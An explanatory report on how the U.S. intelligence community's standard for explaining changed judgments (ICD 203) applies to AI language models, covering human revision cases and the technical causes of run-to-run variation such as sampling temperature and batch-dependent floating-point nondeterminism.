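# Run-to-Run Consistency and the Explanation of Changed Judgments in AI Intelligence Analysis

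## What the standard asks of an analyst who changes a judgment

One of the written standards for United States intelligence analysts requires them to state when a conclusion departs from what the agencies published earlier and to explain what led to the change. AI language models, the programs behind chatbots, make this harder because they can give a new answer when the evidence hasn't changed. Suppose that on Monday an analyst gives an AI system a folder of reports and asks whether a foreign government will close a strait to shipping this year. The system answers that closure is "unlikely". On Tuesday, with no new reporting, a colleague gives the same system the same folder and question, and it answers "likely". If Monday's answer went into a published paper, the colleague now has to explain the change to readers, and the only explanation may be that the system was run twice.

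The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees U.S. intelligence agencies, sets out nine "tradecraft standards" for analytic products in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The seventh, called the change standard here, covers changes to judgments. The directive defines a judgment as a conclusion based on intelligence information, analysis and assumptions, such as "Iran is unlikely to do X this year." Analysts call this standard "consistency", according to *Benchmarking Best Practices* (Bishop 2024). The nickname is a little misleading, because analysts may change a judgment whenever they have grounds to, as long as they explain the change.

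### The change standard, clause by clause

Under the opening clause, a product should state whether its major judgments on a topic are consistent with "previously published analysis", depart from it, or amount to initial coverage. This duty covers only major judgments, and the comparison is only with published analysis. If Monday's "unlikely" appeared only in a chat window or a draft, nobody has to account for it on Tuesday. The comparison is with the published analysis on the topic, not the author's own recollection, so an analyst who takes over a subject must account for the previous analyst's published judgments. The same applies to the colleague in the example if Monday's judgment was published, even though someone else handled the question that day.

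Products should also explain what caused the change, by making clear how "new information or different reasoning" led to the judgments in them. New information might be an intercepted message or a satellite photograph. Different reasoning means that the analyst came to read the same evidence differently, for instance by dropping an assumption that no longer looked safe. Because the phrase "led to" is about causes, an analyst who lists recent reports beside a new judgment has not met the standard unless those reports actually produced the change.

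Tuesday's answer does not seem to count as "different reasoning" unless somebody has compared its argument with Monday's and found it better. On a literal reading perhaps it could, because the system will usually print an argument with its answer, and Tuesday's will differ from Monday's. But an analyst who has changed her reasoning can point to what was wrong with the old argument, or to what the new one takes in that the old one missed. Two arguments from two runs of a program need not be related in this way, and a third run on Wednesday might bring Monday's back. ODNI wrote the clause for human analysts in 2015 and did not address this case, but the clause's purpose seems to settle it. A policymaker who reads that different reasoning led to a change will assume that somebody compared the two arguments and found the second better, so the explanation is false if nobody did.

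The explanation need not be long or detailed. ODNI requires only that analysts avoid "boilerplate language". "This assessment reflects a review of all available reporting" would fit any paper on any subject, so a reader learns nothing from it. Two sentences are enough to give the old judgment, the new one and the cause: "In May we judged closure unlikely. We now judge it likely, because two sources report that the navy has moved mines to the coast." Language models produce boilerplate very easily, which is a reason to read their explanations with this rule in mind.

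The requirement is lighter for recurrent products, such as daily crisis reports, which should note any change in judgments but need not confirm that nothing has changed. A reader who finds no note in Tuesday's edition will therefore assume that Monday's judgment stands. If an AI system drafts the daily report and its wording slips from "unlikely" to "likely" while no one compares the editions, the reader receives a changed judgment without a note, which by convention means that the judgment has not changed.

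Under the standard's last clause, analysts should fully consider significant differences in judgment, such as those between two agencies, and bring them to the attention of the customer (the trade's word for the official who reads the product). The summary of the standard in ODNI's *Objectivity*, a page on the office's archived website, gives this duty the same weight as the duty to explain change. The duty is awkward to apply to AI. When two agencies put the same question to their systems and get different answers, the customer should be told, but someone first has to find out whether the analysts disagree or the answers differ only because the systems' output varies from run to run.

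The change standard uses "should" throughout, but under an earlier, firmer sentence in the directive, all analytic products "shall be consistent with" the standards. Agencies apply the standards in a manner that suits each product's purpose, sources, deadline and readers. An overnight note therefore needs less explanation of a changed judgment than a long formal estimate does, but it still needs some.

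### The rule against clinging to old judgments

The same directive rules out solving the Monday and Tuesday problem by storing Monday's answer and returning it whenever the question comes up again. Its first general standard, on objectivity, requires analysts to stay alert to the influence of existing judgments and to consider "alternative perspectives and contrary information". Earlier judgments should not leave analysis "unduly constrained" when new developments call for a modification. The word "unduly" implies that some constraint is acceptable. An analyst may reasonably want more than one doubtful report before overturning a view that colleagues built over years.

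The two provisions cover opposite faults. An analyst who changes a judgment when neither the evidence nor the quality of the reasoning has changed cannot honestly explain the change, and so cannot meet the change standard. If weighty new evidence arrives and the analyst keeps the old judgment out of habit, that breaches the objectivity standard. The system with the stored answer would do well while nothing changed but fail when the navy moved its mines. A low rate of change is therefore poor evidence that a system complies. A compliant system would respond to evidence and better arguments, and to little else.

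Other parts of the directive help analysts prepare for a change in judgment. Under the standards on uncertainty, assumptions and alternative hypotheses, analysts should name "indicators", observable developments that would alter a judgment, its uncertainty or the likelihood of an alternative. If an analyst writes on Monday that mine-laying would change the assessment, readers can check Tuesday's revision against whether anyone detected mine-laying. Analysts should also state the assumptions an argument depends on and what follows if they prove wrong. This helps readers check the other permitted cause of change, because when an assumption fails they can see which judgments depended on it.

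### Origins, amendments and the current text

The directive grew out of intelligence failures over the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. In October 2002 the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal joint product, on the Iraqi weapons. War followed in 2003, and a search failed to find the weapons. The estimate was among those that stated confidence without explaining the term, according to a National Intelligence University study of confidence levels that ODNI (2024) released under the Freedom of Information Act. Congress responded to the attacks and the estimate by passing the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004. One section, now in the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, required the new Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible within 180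 days for the quality of finished intelligence, including its "proper analytic tradecraft".

FAS's *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX* records that Director J. M. McConnell issued the first Directive 203 on 21 June 2007. That directive already called for products to identify indicators that would "prompt revision of existing judgments", as quoted in the ODNI study. Bishop counts four tradecraft standards in the 2004 act, eight in the 2007 directive and nine in the version that Director James Clapper signed on 2 January 2015, which superseded the first and is now in force.

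ODNI has since made two technical amendments, but their stated purposes do not concern the change standard. One reorganises the office of the analytic ombuds, an official who hears analysts' complaints about bias and politicisation. The public text dates this amendment 21 January 2022, which cannot be right because the amendment cites a memorandum that the Director's office dates to 22 August 2022. The true date is probably 21 December 2022, which appears in the file name of a copy on ODNI's website that Bishop links to. The other amendment, undated in the public text, requires agency heads to ensure that analysts receive annual training on the standards. It most likely followed a law of 23 December 2022, reproduced in the U.S. Code, in which Congress ordered a policy on such training.

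No newer version of Directive 203 appears in public. ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes it, with a notice that the community's policies are "currently under review for compliance with Executive direction". The FAS list of the same name gives the 2015 date and no successor, although it records changes to other directives as late as March 2025. It also shows a separate directive on artificial intelligence, number 505, from 17 January 2025. Neither list is dated, and the review may yet produce a new text. For now, any proposal to amend Directive 203 for AI starts from the 2015 wording.

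Human analysts comply with the standards unevenly, so comparing a machine with them does not mean comparing it with perfect compliance. ODNI grades a sample of each agency's products on a four-point scale for each standard. Bishop reports that champions and many critics of the standards agree they are better than what came before, though some critics regard them as elementary. The DoD Inspector General (2023) found that during the COVID-19 pandemic, new analysts at four military organisations, including Cyber Command and the Office of Naval Intelligence, received no training on the directive's tradecraft standards. Cyber Command also had no internal programme for reviewing its products. In December 2025 Congress removed the Director's duty to brief it each year on the product reviews, but until December 2027 agency heads must still certify each year whether their analysts completed the training.

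### Likelihood and confidence

Whether a judgment has changed depends partly on how the analyst words it. ODNI requires an analyst who expresses a probability in words to use one of two sets of terms. The terms in both sets correspond to the same seven probability ranges, here called likelihood bands.

| Range | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
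| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use one set of terms within a product. Analysts who mix the two sets must add a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same probability. The bands range in width from four percentage points at the ends to twenty-five for "unlikely" and "likely". Neighbouring bands share their edges, so 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely".

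These details affect what counts as a change. The move from "unlikely" to "likely" in the opening example skips the middle band, but it could be as small as ten points, from 45% to 55%, or as large as sixty, from 20% to 80%. If a model's estimate drifts from 44% to 46% between runs, it crosses into a new band and the reader sees a new judgment. An estimate that goes from 56% to 79% has moved much further, but the term is still "likely". Measuring how far a system's judgments shift therefore requires the underlying numbers as well as the terms. The directive sets no threshold for how large a shift within a band amounts to a changed judgment.

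A confidence level (high, moderate or low) describes how well founded a judgment is, given the sources and reasoning behind it, whereas a likelihood describes the event. For example, an observer can have high confidence that a coin has an even chance of landing heads. ODNI forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence, because readers confuse the two. Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director at ODNI, had ordered this separation for the most senior products in 2013, after officials who read them complained. The Defense Intelligence Agency had experimented with separating the two in 1976, using percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for confidence in its source material, but then dropped the scheme.

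The separation of likelihood from confidence has not worked very well. According to the ODNI study, which uses information up to April 2019, the directive never defined the confidence levels, so agencies chose their own criteria. All put the quality of sources first, and some also weighed the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Analysts seemed to default to "moderate" in many products. The two scales also may not be fully separable, which the study illustrates with two invented forecasts. It is plausible that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow, with moderate confidence, but it makes no sense to say with low confidence that it will "almost certainly" invade, because weak evidence cannot support near-certainty.

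The wording of the change standard leaves it unclear whether a judgment has changed when only the analyst's confidence has. For example, new reporting may confirm an old estimate and raise confidence from low to high while the likelihood stays at "likely". That increase is important to the reader, so it is safer for the analyst to report any change in either likelihood or confidence and explain the cause of each.

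### What a language model is, and why it does not remember Monday

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. Software then picks a token, usually with some element of chance, adds it to the text and has the model calculate again. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the pick. A full answer takes hundreds or thousands of these steps.

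Developers train the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts a vast body of text well. In ordinary use the parameters stay fixed, so a question the model answers on Monday leaves no trace in them on Tuesday.

The input text does vary. The prompt is the text a user or program supplies, including the question, any instructions, and documents such as the folder of reports in the example. The context window is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can work with at one time, including the answer it is producing. Neither a cable nor Monday's conversation can affect the answer unless it is in the window. Some chat products appear to remember earlier sessions because surrounding software saves text and inserts it into later prompts or lets the model search for it.

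The change standard assumes that an analyst can tell a revision from run-to-run variation. A revision is a change of judgment caused by new information or different reasoning. A run is one complete execution of a model, or of a larger system built around one, on a given question and body of evidence. Run-to-run variation means differences between runs that had the same model, question and evidence. If the system searches a live database, a later run may have different documents in its context window, in which case the evidence is not the same.

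A human analyst who wrote "unlikely" on Monday will normally remember it on Tuesday, and can at least try to recall why. A model without stored text cannot make the comparison that the standard's opening clause requires unless someone supplies the published record, because the earlier judgment is not in its input. But once supplied, the old judgment becomes part of the text from which the model calculates the new one, and may bias the new judgment toward the old. The objectivity standard warns human analysts about this same influence of existing judgments.

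### Agencies' use of such models in 2026

The question is practical because AI adoption is moving fast. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force, including an initiative to turn intelligence into military capabilities faster (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). In July, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quoted CIA director John Ratcliffe as saying that the agency could not wait for a "risk-free approach" to new technology, since none exists.

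*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story from September, describes an intelligence report that circulated across the military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Schuler's summary of the story, an analyst at Special Operations Command had questioned a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials went back to the underlying intelligence and found the error.

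The account rests on four anonymous sources, and U.S. Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). It doesn't show run-to-run variation, because nobody reported asking the chatbot twice, and a second run might have repeated the mistake. It bears on the change standard only indirectly. The familiar format apparently made a chatbot's output look like an analyst's considered work, and it could also make a random flip from "unlikely" to "likely" look like a considered revision. In Edmondson's *Judgment Under Tempo*, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence warns more generally that digital platforms which reward speed and legibility can make restraint harder to sustain. CNN also found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems under different safety procedures,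 with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

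## How human analysts explain changes and how consistent they are

Human analysts' record of explaining changed judgments is the standard an AI system has to match. Little of that record is public, because most intelligence products stay classified. A few well-known cases have come out through declassification, lawsuits and leaks. In most of them, outsiders can see that a judgment changed, but finding out why is much harder.

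### New information: Iran's nuclear programme, 2007

In May 2005, U.S. intelligence agencies assessed with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In November 2007 they judged, again with high confidence, that Iran had halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003. Since the halt they described came before the 2005 assessment, they were correcting their earlier judgment rather than reporting a later change in Iran's conduct.

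*The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (Treverton, 2013), a case study for the CIA, reprints the declassified key judgments, which end with a table comparing the 2005 judgments with the new ones. The drafters also wrote that they "continue to assess" that Iran had no nuclear weapon, but that Iran seemed less determined to get one "than we have been judging since 2005". Readers can see which judgments changed and which did not, as the opening clause of the change standard requires.

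New reporting caused the change. By early June 2007 the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates such estimates, had a nearly finished draft that essentially repeated the 2005 judgments. The council stopped the process when the agencies began to evaluate new intelligence. Analysts checked the new and old material against each other. They worried that Iran might have planted the new material, and they added an annex on other ways to interpret it.

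The sequence is close to a natural experiment. Two years after the first assessment, the agencies still lacked the decisive evidence and were about to give the same answer. They changed it only when the evidence arrived. This is the pattern the standard requires, although the drafters knew the 2005 answer and may simply have stuck to it.

Outsiders could check very little of this at the time. The published judgments gave a cut-off date for reporting, 31 October 2007, but did not describe the new intelligence. A month after the release, Phillips (2008) complained in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, a critique for the Heritage Foundation, that what had prompted the reversal was "not known". The account of the halted draft comes from a later book by Thomas Fingar, who chaired the council, and from Treverton. The public still does not know what the new information was.

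Insiders could examine the estimate more closely. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, recalled spending several afternoons in his office questioning two of the people who wrote it and demanding that they prove their case, which he said they did.

The estimate also shows a drawback of drawing attention to change. The agency heads put the halt in the opening sentence because it was the most important new finding. This placement also fitted the first version of Directive 203, then five months old. A footnote explained that "nuclear weapons program" excluded Iran's declared enrichment work, the main target of U.S. policy. Most readers missed the footnote, and President Bush found the opening "eye-popping". The agencies' timeline for when Iran could produce enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb had not changed, but the press barely noticed. Treverton thought the rule about leading with what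 had changed overrode the need for context.

Donald Kerr, the deputy director of national intelligence, said the agencies were publishing because their understanding had changed and they wanted an accurate account available. FAS pointed out that Congress had already directed the Director to prepare an unclassified summary.

### Different reasoning: the origin of COVID-19, 2025

For years the CIA declined to favour either a natural or a laboratory origin for the pandemic. On 25 January 2025 a spokesperson announced a shift in a statement that HealthDay's *CIA now backs lab leak theory for COVID19 but confidence remains low* (2025) quotes in full. The agency now assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was "more likely than a natural origin", but still considered both plausible. "More likely than" is not one of the directive's seven likelihood bands, and could mean a probability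 of 51% or 90%. The sentence also combines a likelihood with a confidence level, which ODNI forbids in analytic products, although this was a press statement.

AP's *The CIA believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* (2025) reported that no new intelligence lay behind the agency's shift toward a lab origin. A source told NBC News that analysts had reviewed existing information, according to ASCP's *CIA Now Says SARS-CoV-2 Is More Likely To Have Been Leaked* (2025), a news digest from a pathologists' society. Fortune (2025) described new analyses of intelligence about the virus's spread and scientific properties. On these accounts, the case is a clear example of a judgment changing because of different reasoning rather than new evidence.

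A document that came out in June 2026 complicates this account. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* quotes a National Intelligence Council memo dated 17 January 2025, which the group obtained by suing ODNI. According to the memo, since 2023 the agencies had evaluated "new information from … open sources", revisited earlier reporting and consulted technical experts, which led the CIA to "more precisely define its position". The quotation omits something before "open sources", so the new information may also have come from other kinds of source.

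New secret intelligence was probably not decisive, but some new information seems to have played a part. The readable text does not show how much that information contributed compared with the rethinking, which argument the CIA dropped, or what was wrong with that argument. The memo is clearer about two other agencies, which changed their confidence in some judgments "because of new reporting", but the censors blacked out the agencies' names and the details.

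An outsider can therefore confirm that the judgment changed but can hardly check why. ODNI's covering letter (2026) lists eight bodies, including ODNI itself, that withheld parts of the two documents it released. Some invoked a legal privilege for communications within and between agencies, which can hide analysts' reasoning even where no secret source is at risk. The redactions are still in dispute. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) reports an argument from James Erdman, a retired officer, that the intelligence reports stayed readable after redaction, which undercuts ODNI's claim that it cannot release more.

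In May 2026, after completing a study of the subject for the Director of National Intelligence, Erdman had told a Senate committee about an earlier change. According to The Washington Times (2026), he claimed that on 12 August 2021 the CIA was considering publicly calling the virus a lab leak, but that this had changed five days later. He said the agency would not hand over the documents his team had asked for, so "we have no idea why that changed" (quoted in *CIA Whistleblower Alleging Massive COVID Cover-Up Involving Dr. Fauci Testifies*, 2026). The CIA dismissed the hearing as political theatre.

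Even if Erdman is right, the change standard would not have required an explanation, because the CIA had published nothing on 12 August for a later product to depart from. His account needs some care because the subject is politically charged. *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove* (DiResta, 2026) treats the then Director's release of related documents that June as a case study in politicising intelligence.

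### Disagreement between agencies: anomalous health incidents, 2025

"Anomalous health incidents" is the U.S. government's term for the unexplained symptoms, often called Havana syndrome, that its personnel abroad began to report in 2016. In March 2023, most of the agencies involved judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible. In ODNI's January 2025 update, five of seven agencies kept that judgment and two changed theirs.

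One of the two now saw a "roughly even chance" that a foreign actor had used a novel weapon or prototype against a small number of the people affected. The other saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had developed such a device, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in the reported incidents. Both held their new views with low confidence. The stated reason was new reporting on foreign weapons research and a review of older reporting.

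The agencies published the split instead of a compromise, in line with the standard's last clause. By the directive's bands, the first of the two agencies differed from the majority by at least 25 percentage points (20% against 45%) on whether anyone had used such a weapon. Averaging the seven agencies' judgments would have hidden that gap. The public version shows how wide the disagreement is and that it concerns both capability and use, but it does not identify the two agencies or the reporting that changed their judgments.

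### Pressure from above: Tren de Aragua, 2025

Sometimes a superior pushes analysts to change a judgment. In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime deportation law of 1798, against members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua, saying the gang was acting at the direction of Venezuela's government. The intelligence agencies had assessed that it was not. Joe Kent, then acting chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, asked analysts to rethink their assessment. In one email, which The New York Times reported that May, he asked for rewriting and more analysis "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS" (Gabbard and Trump).

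The National Intelligence Council kept the main judgment in a memo of 7 April 2025, concluding that the Venezuelan government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. FBI analysts dissented in part, judging that some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members to migrate. In May Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy. Her office said the dismissals were part of an effort to end the politicisation of intelligence.

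A request to review a judgment can be legitimate, because a second look can turn up a real flaw. Outgoing Biden officials, for example, ordered the review that produced the CIA's COVID-19 judgment. But a superior's wishes are neither new information nor different reasoning. If the analysts had reversed their judgment to please Kent, an honest explanation would have had to cite his request, and an agency would be very unlikely to publish that.

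Outsiders can check this case better than the other three, because the memo was released under the Freedom of Information Act and the emails reached the press. They can compare what a superior asked for, and why, with what the analysts then wrote.

### How well reviewers agree on quality

The standards can constrain analysts only if reviewers agree on whether a product meets them. ODNI's Analytic Integrity and Standards staff grade products with a detailed rating scale. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether different people using a lightly adapted version of this scale reach the same verdict.

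The raters were fifteen people with postgraduate training, mostly in the humanities, and experience of marking essays. They practised on sample reports and settled their differences in a two-hour session, then each scored the same 64 reports alone over four working days. Individuals and teams had written the reports in answer to four invented intelligence problems, each containing all the information needed to solve it.

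The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the reports rather than differences between the raters or chance. By the convention they used, a value below 0.40 is poor and one above 0.75 is excellent.

| Number of raters averaged | Intraclass correlation | Conventional label |
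|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | poor |
| 2 | 0.498 | fair |
| 3 | 0.608 | good |
| 6 | 0.768 | excellent |
| 15 | 0.897 | excellent |

Averaging works because the raters' individual quirks partly cancel. If one rater's reliability is *r*, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.366, it predicts about 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen, close to what the team measured. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters per product, but warn that consistent scores aren't necessarily accurate, because adding raters doesn't remove a bias they all share.

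Training also seems to improve agreement. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman) describes two smaller experiments in which postgraduate students in London applied the scale, usually three to a report. Agreement among 41 students without training was 0.294. After a 45-minute group exercise, a different set of 36 students reached 0.612 on reports that the first set had found especially hard to agree on. The second figure is based on only ten reports, and its 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.89, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

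ODNI's reviewers may do better than these novices, because two of them assess each product independently and discuss it before a third checks the result. But real products are harder to grade than self-contained puzzles.

All this evidence is indirect for the change standard, because both teams left that criterion out. The invented problems had no earlier analysis for a report to agree with or depart from. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether two reviewers would agree that an explanation of a changed judgment is adequate.

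The raters' complaints about the scale suggest problems that such a test might have. Some thought the scale rewarded the presence of a feature over its quality, and one felt that it "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Similarly, a reviewer who checks only that an explanation is present would give credit to "our judgment has changed because of new reporting" whether or not the reporting caused the change. Other raters could not tell "fair" from "good", or found that two criteria overlapped. The scale also did not specify how much each criterion should count towards a total.

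Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that influential insiders shaped the norms of intelligence analysis without systematic tests of whether the recommended methods work. They also argue that some of those methods could be making analysis worse.

### How well people agree with themselves

Run-to-run variation in a model is more like one person answering the same question twice than two people disagreeing. There is little public data on how consistent individual intelligence analysts are, but some exists for other professions. Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007), in *Inconsistency of expert judgment-based estimates of software development effort*, asked seven experienced software professionals over three months to estimate the work needed for sixty tasks, six of which appeared twice. A person's two estimates for the same task differed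 by 71% on average, and the correlation between them was 0.7. These were estimates of hours, not probabilities, so the 71% figure cannot be converted into a number of likelihood bands, but it shows that experience does not guarantee consistent answers.

Stability isn't the goal when the evidence keeps changing. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied a four-year forecasting tournament with more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters updated often and in small steps. Less accurate forecasters tended to reaffirm their first answer or make rare, large revisions.

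Updating in small steps makes it harder to follow a rule about explaining changes. A careful forecaster might move from 40% to 58% in nine small steps over a summer, with no single report responsible for more than a few points. The published term would change from "unlikely" to "likely", and an explanation that cited only the latest report would be misleading. The explanation should describe the evidence that has accumulated since the last published judgment.

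Frequent small changes are also weak evidence of skill in a system whose output is partly random. The tournament's best forecasters changed their estimates in response to what they learned. Random variation can move a model's estimate between 42% and 47% every day, which looks like diligent updating but is unrelated to the news.

### "Humans are inconsistent too"

Defenders of AI in analysis can reasonably cite these results. A single reviewer's grade is unreliable, and experienced professionals contradict their own earlier estimates, so an agency that rejected a model for any variation would be holding it to a standard its staff do not meet. Pooling several independent answers, a remedy for inconsistency in people, may also work for models, as long as the answers' errors differ.

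Human analysts differ from AI models in how they can explain a changed judgment. A named analyst normally remembers what she wrote in May and develops her June judgment from it. She can say that she had trusted a source who has since proved unreliable, and a sceptical colleague can ask when she learned this and look up the report. Hayden's afternoons with the analysts who wrote the Iran estimate were this kind of check. A fresh run of a model questioned about Monday's answer produces only new text about it, not a first-hand account from the run that gave that answer.

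An analyst's memory can help explain a changed judgment only if she is free to say what she remembers and someone is allowed to ask her. Erdman's team could not get the CIA's records of August 2021. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) warns that intelligence staff are learning from firings and revoked security clearances that only silence will protect their jobs. Analysts also misremember, and may sincerely give a reason that was not the real one.

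Consistency on a repeated question is easier to check in a model than in a human analyst. An analyst asked the same question twenty times can simply repeat her first answer, so the agency learns little about her consistency. With a model, the agency can ask the question in a hundred separate runs, none with access to the others, and count how often the answer changes.

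## Why a language model gives different answers to the same question

If an agency asked a model the question about the strait in a hundred separate runs, some of the answers would probably differ, for largely unrelated reasons. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on AI agents, sorts these causes by where they arise. Software may pick each token partly at random. The arithmetic behind the picks can vary slightly with the load on the server. A system that searches for documents itself may find different ones, and the provider may have changed the model since the last run. The analyst sees only the changed answer, which looks much the same whatever the cause.

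### Chance in the choice of each word

To calculate how likely each token is to come next, the model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, *T* is the temperature, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities.

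Suppose the model has already produced "We judge that closure this year is", and only three tokens have scores high enough to matter: "unlikely" with 2.0, "likely" with 1.6, and "roughly" (the start of "roughly even") with 0.5. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Temperature | "unlikely" | "likely" | "roughly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.6% | 35.7% | 20.6% |
| 1 | 52.8% | 35.4% | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 30.0% | 3.3% |
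| 0.2 | 88.0% | 11.9% | under 0.1% |

A low temperature widens the gaps between scores, so the software picks the highest-scoring token more often. Two runs that reached this point would print different words about 58% of the time at temperature 1 and about 21% of the time at 0.2. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and always takes that token.

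The random numbers come from a procedure that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, a run can therefore involve chance and still be repeatable, as long as the model, input, settings and arithmetic all stay the same.

Runs often diverge well before they reach the judgment. A model usually writes out some argument first, and each word becomes input for the words that follow. If one run happens to begin with the navy's capabilities and another with the government's need for oil revenue, the model may be almost certain to write "likely" by the end of one argument and "unlikely" by the end of the other. Both runs would then look confident judging by the probabilities at the last word.

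### Why temperature zero does not settle it

Most commercial services do not return the same text every time for the same question, even when an analyst sets the temperature to zero, because of how computers add numbers.

A computer keeps only a fixed number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the result of a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and rounds back to 1,230. Adding another 4 again changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the resulting 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Real machines keep more digits, but a token's score is the result of an enormous number of such sums.

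The order changes because servers group requests from many users into batches. Graphics processors (GPUs) are most efficient when they process a lot at once, and they divide the work differently for batches of different sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If a request is alone in its batch, the chip splits the sum between two processing units to keep both busy, and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). With four requests in the batch, each unit has enough work to handle whole requests, and adds the numbers in each one in sequence, *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*. Other users' requests can therefore change the last digits of a user's result.

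*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the different answers to changes in the batch of requests that a server processes together. The batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which no single user can see or control. The essay rejected the explanation engineers had often given, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. On a GPU, the same multiplication of the same data gave exactly the same result a thousand times, and a server that receives exactly the same batch returns the same output.

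To measure the effect, the company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model from Alibaba, at temperature zero. It got 80 different completions of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". When the company switched to calculation routines that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 completions were identical.

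Both birthplaces are correct, so that first difference did no harm. But once two texts differ in one token, they seldom converge again. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran requests through Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time and then again in ordinary batches. The two versions commonly matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but for most requests the next matching stretch was close to zero tokens long. Because this measure compares tokens, a harmless paraphrase counts as a difference just as a reversed conclusion does.

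### From a near-tie to an opposite judgment

Rounding differences are small, so they usually don't change which token the model picks, because one token leads the rest by a wide margin. They matter when the top two tokens are nearly tied.

With only two candidates, softmax depends only on the gap between their scores. Suppose "unlikely" leads "likely" by 3. Its probability is 95.3%, and if rounding reduces that lead by 0.03, the probability falls to 95.1%. If "unlikely" leads by just 0.02, the same shift lowers its probability from 50.5% to 49.8%. That change is also less than one percentage point, but at temperature zero the software prints the higher-scoring word, so the output changes from "unlikely" to "likely".

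*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) tested where such flips occur. It compared 32,640 token choices that a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, made when each text was processed alone with the choices it made when the text was in a batch of 32. Batching changed 62 choices (0.19%), all among the 4.3% where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. Repeating the solo runs changed none.

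Even at such a low rate, a longer answer is more likely to contain a changed token. In a related test that used school mathematics problems and a lower-precision number format, 53.8% of the answers differed in at least one token between solo and batched runs.

Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of chip, 50 times per setting. Token probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. Fu and colleagues also found larger changes in larger batches, but Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical disturbance varied by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64.

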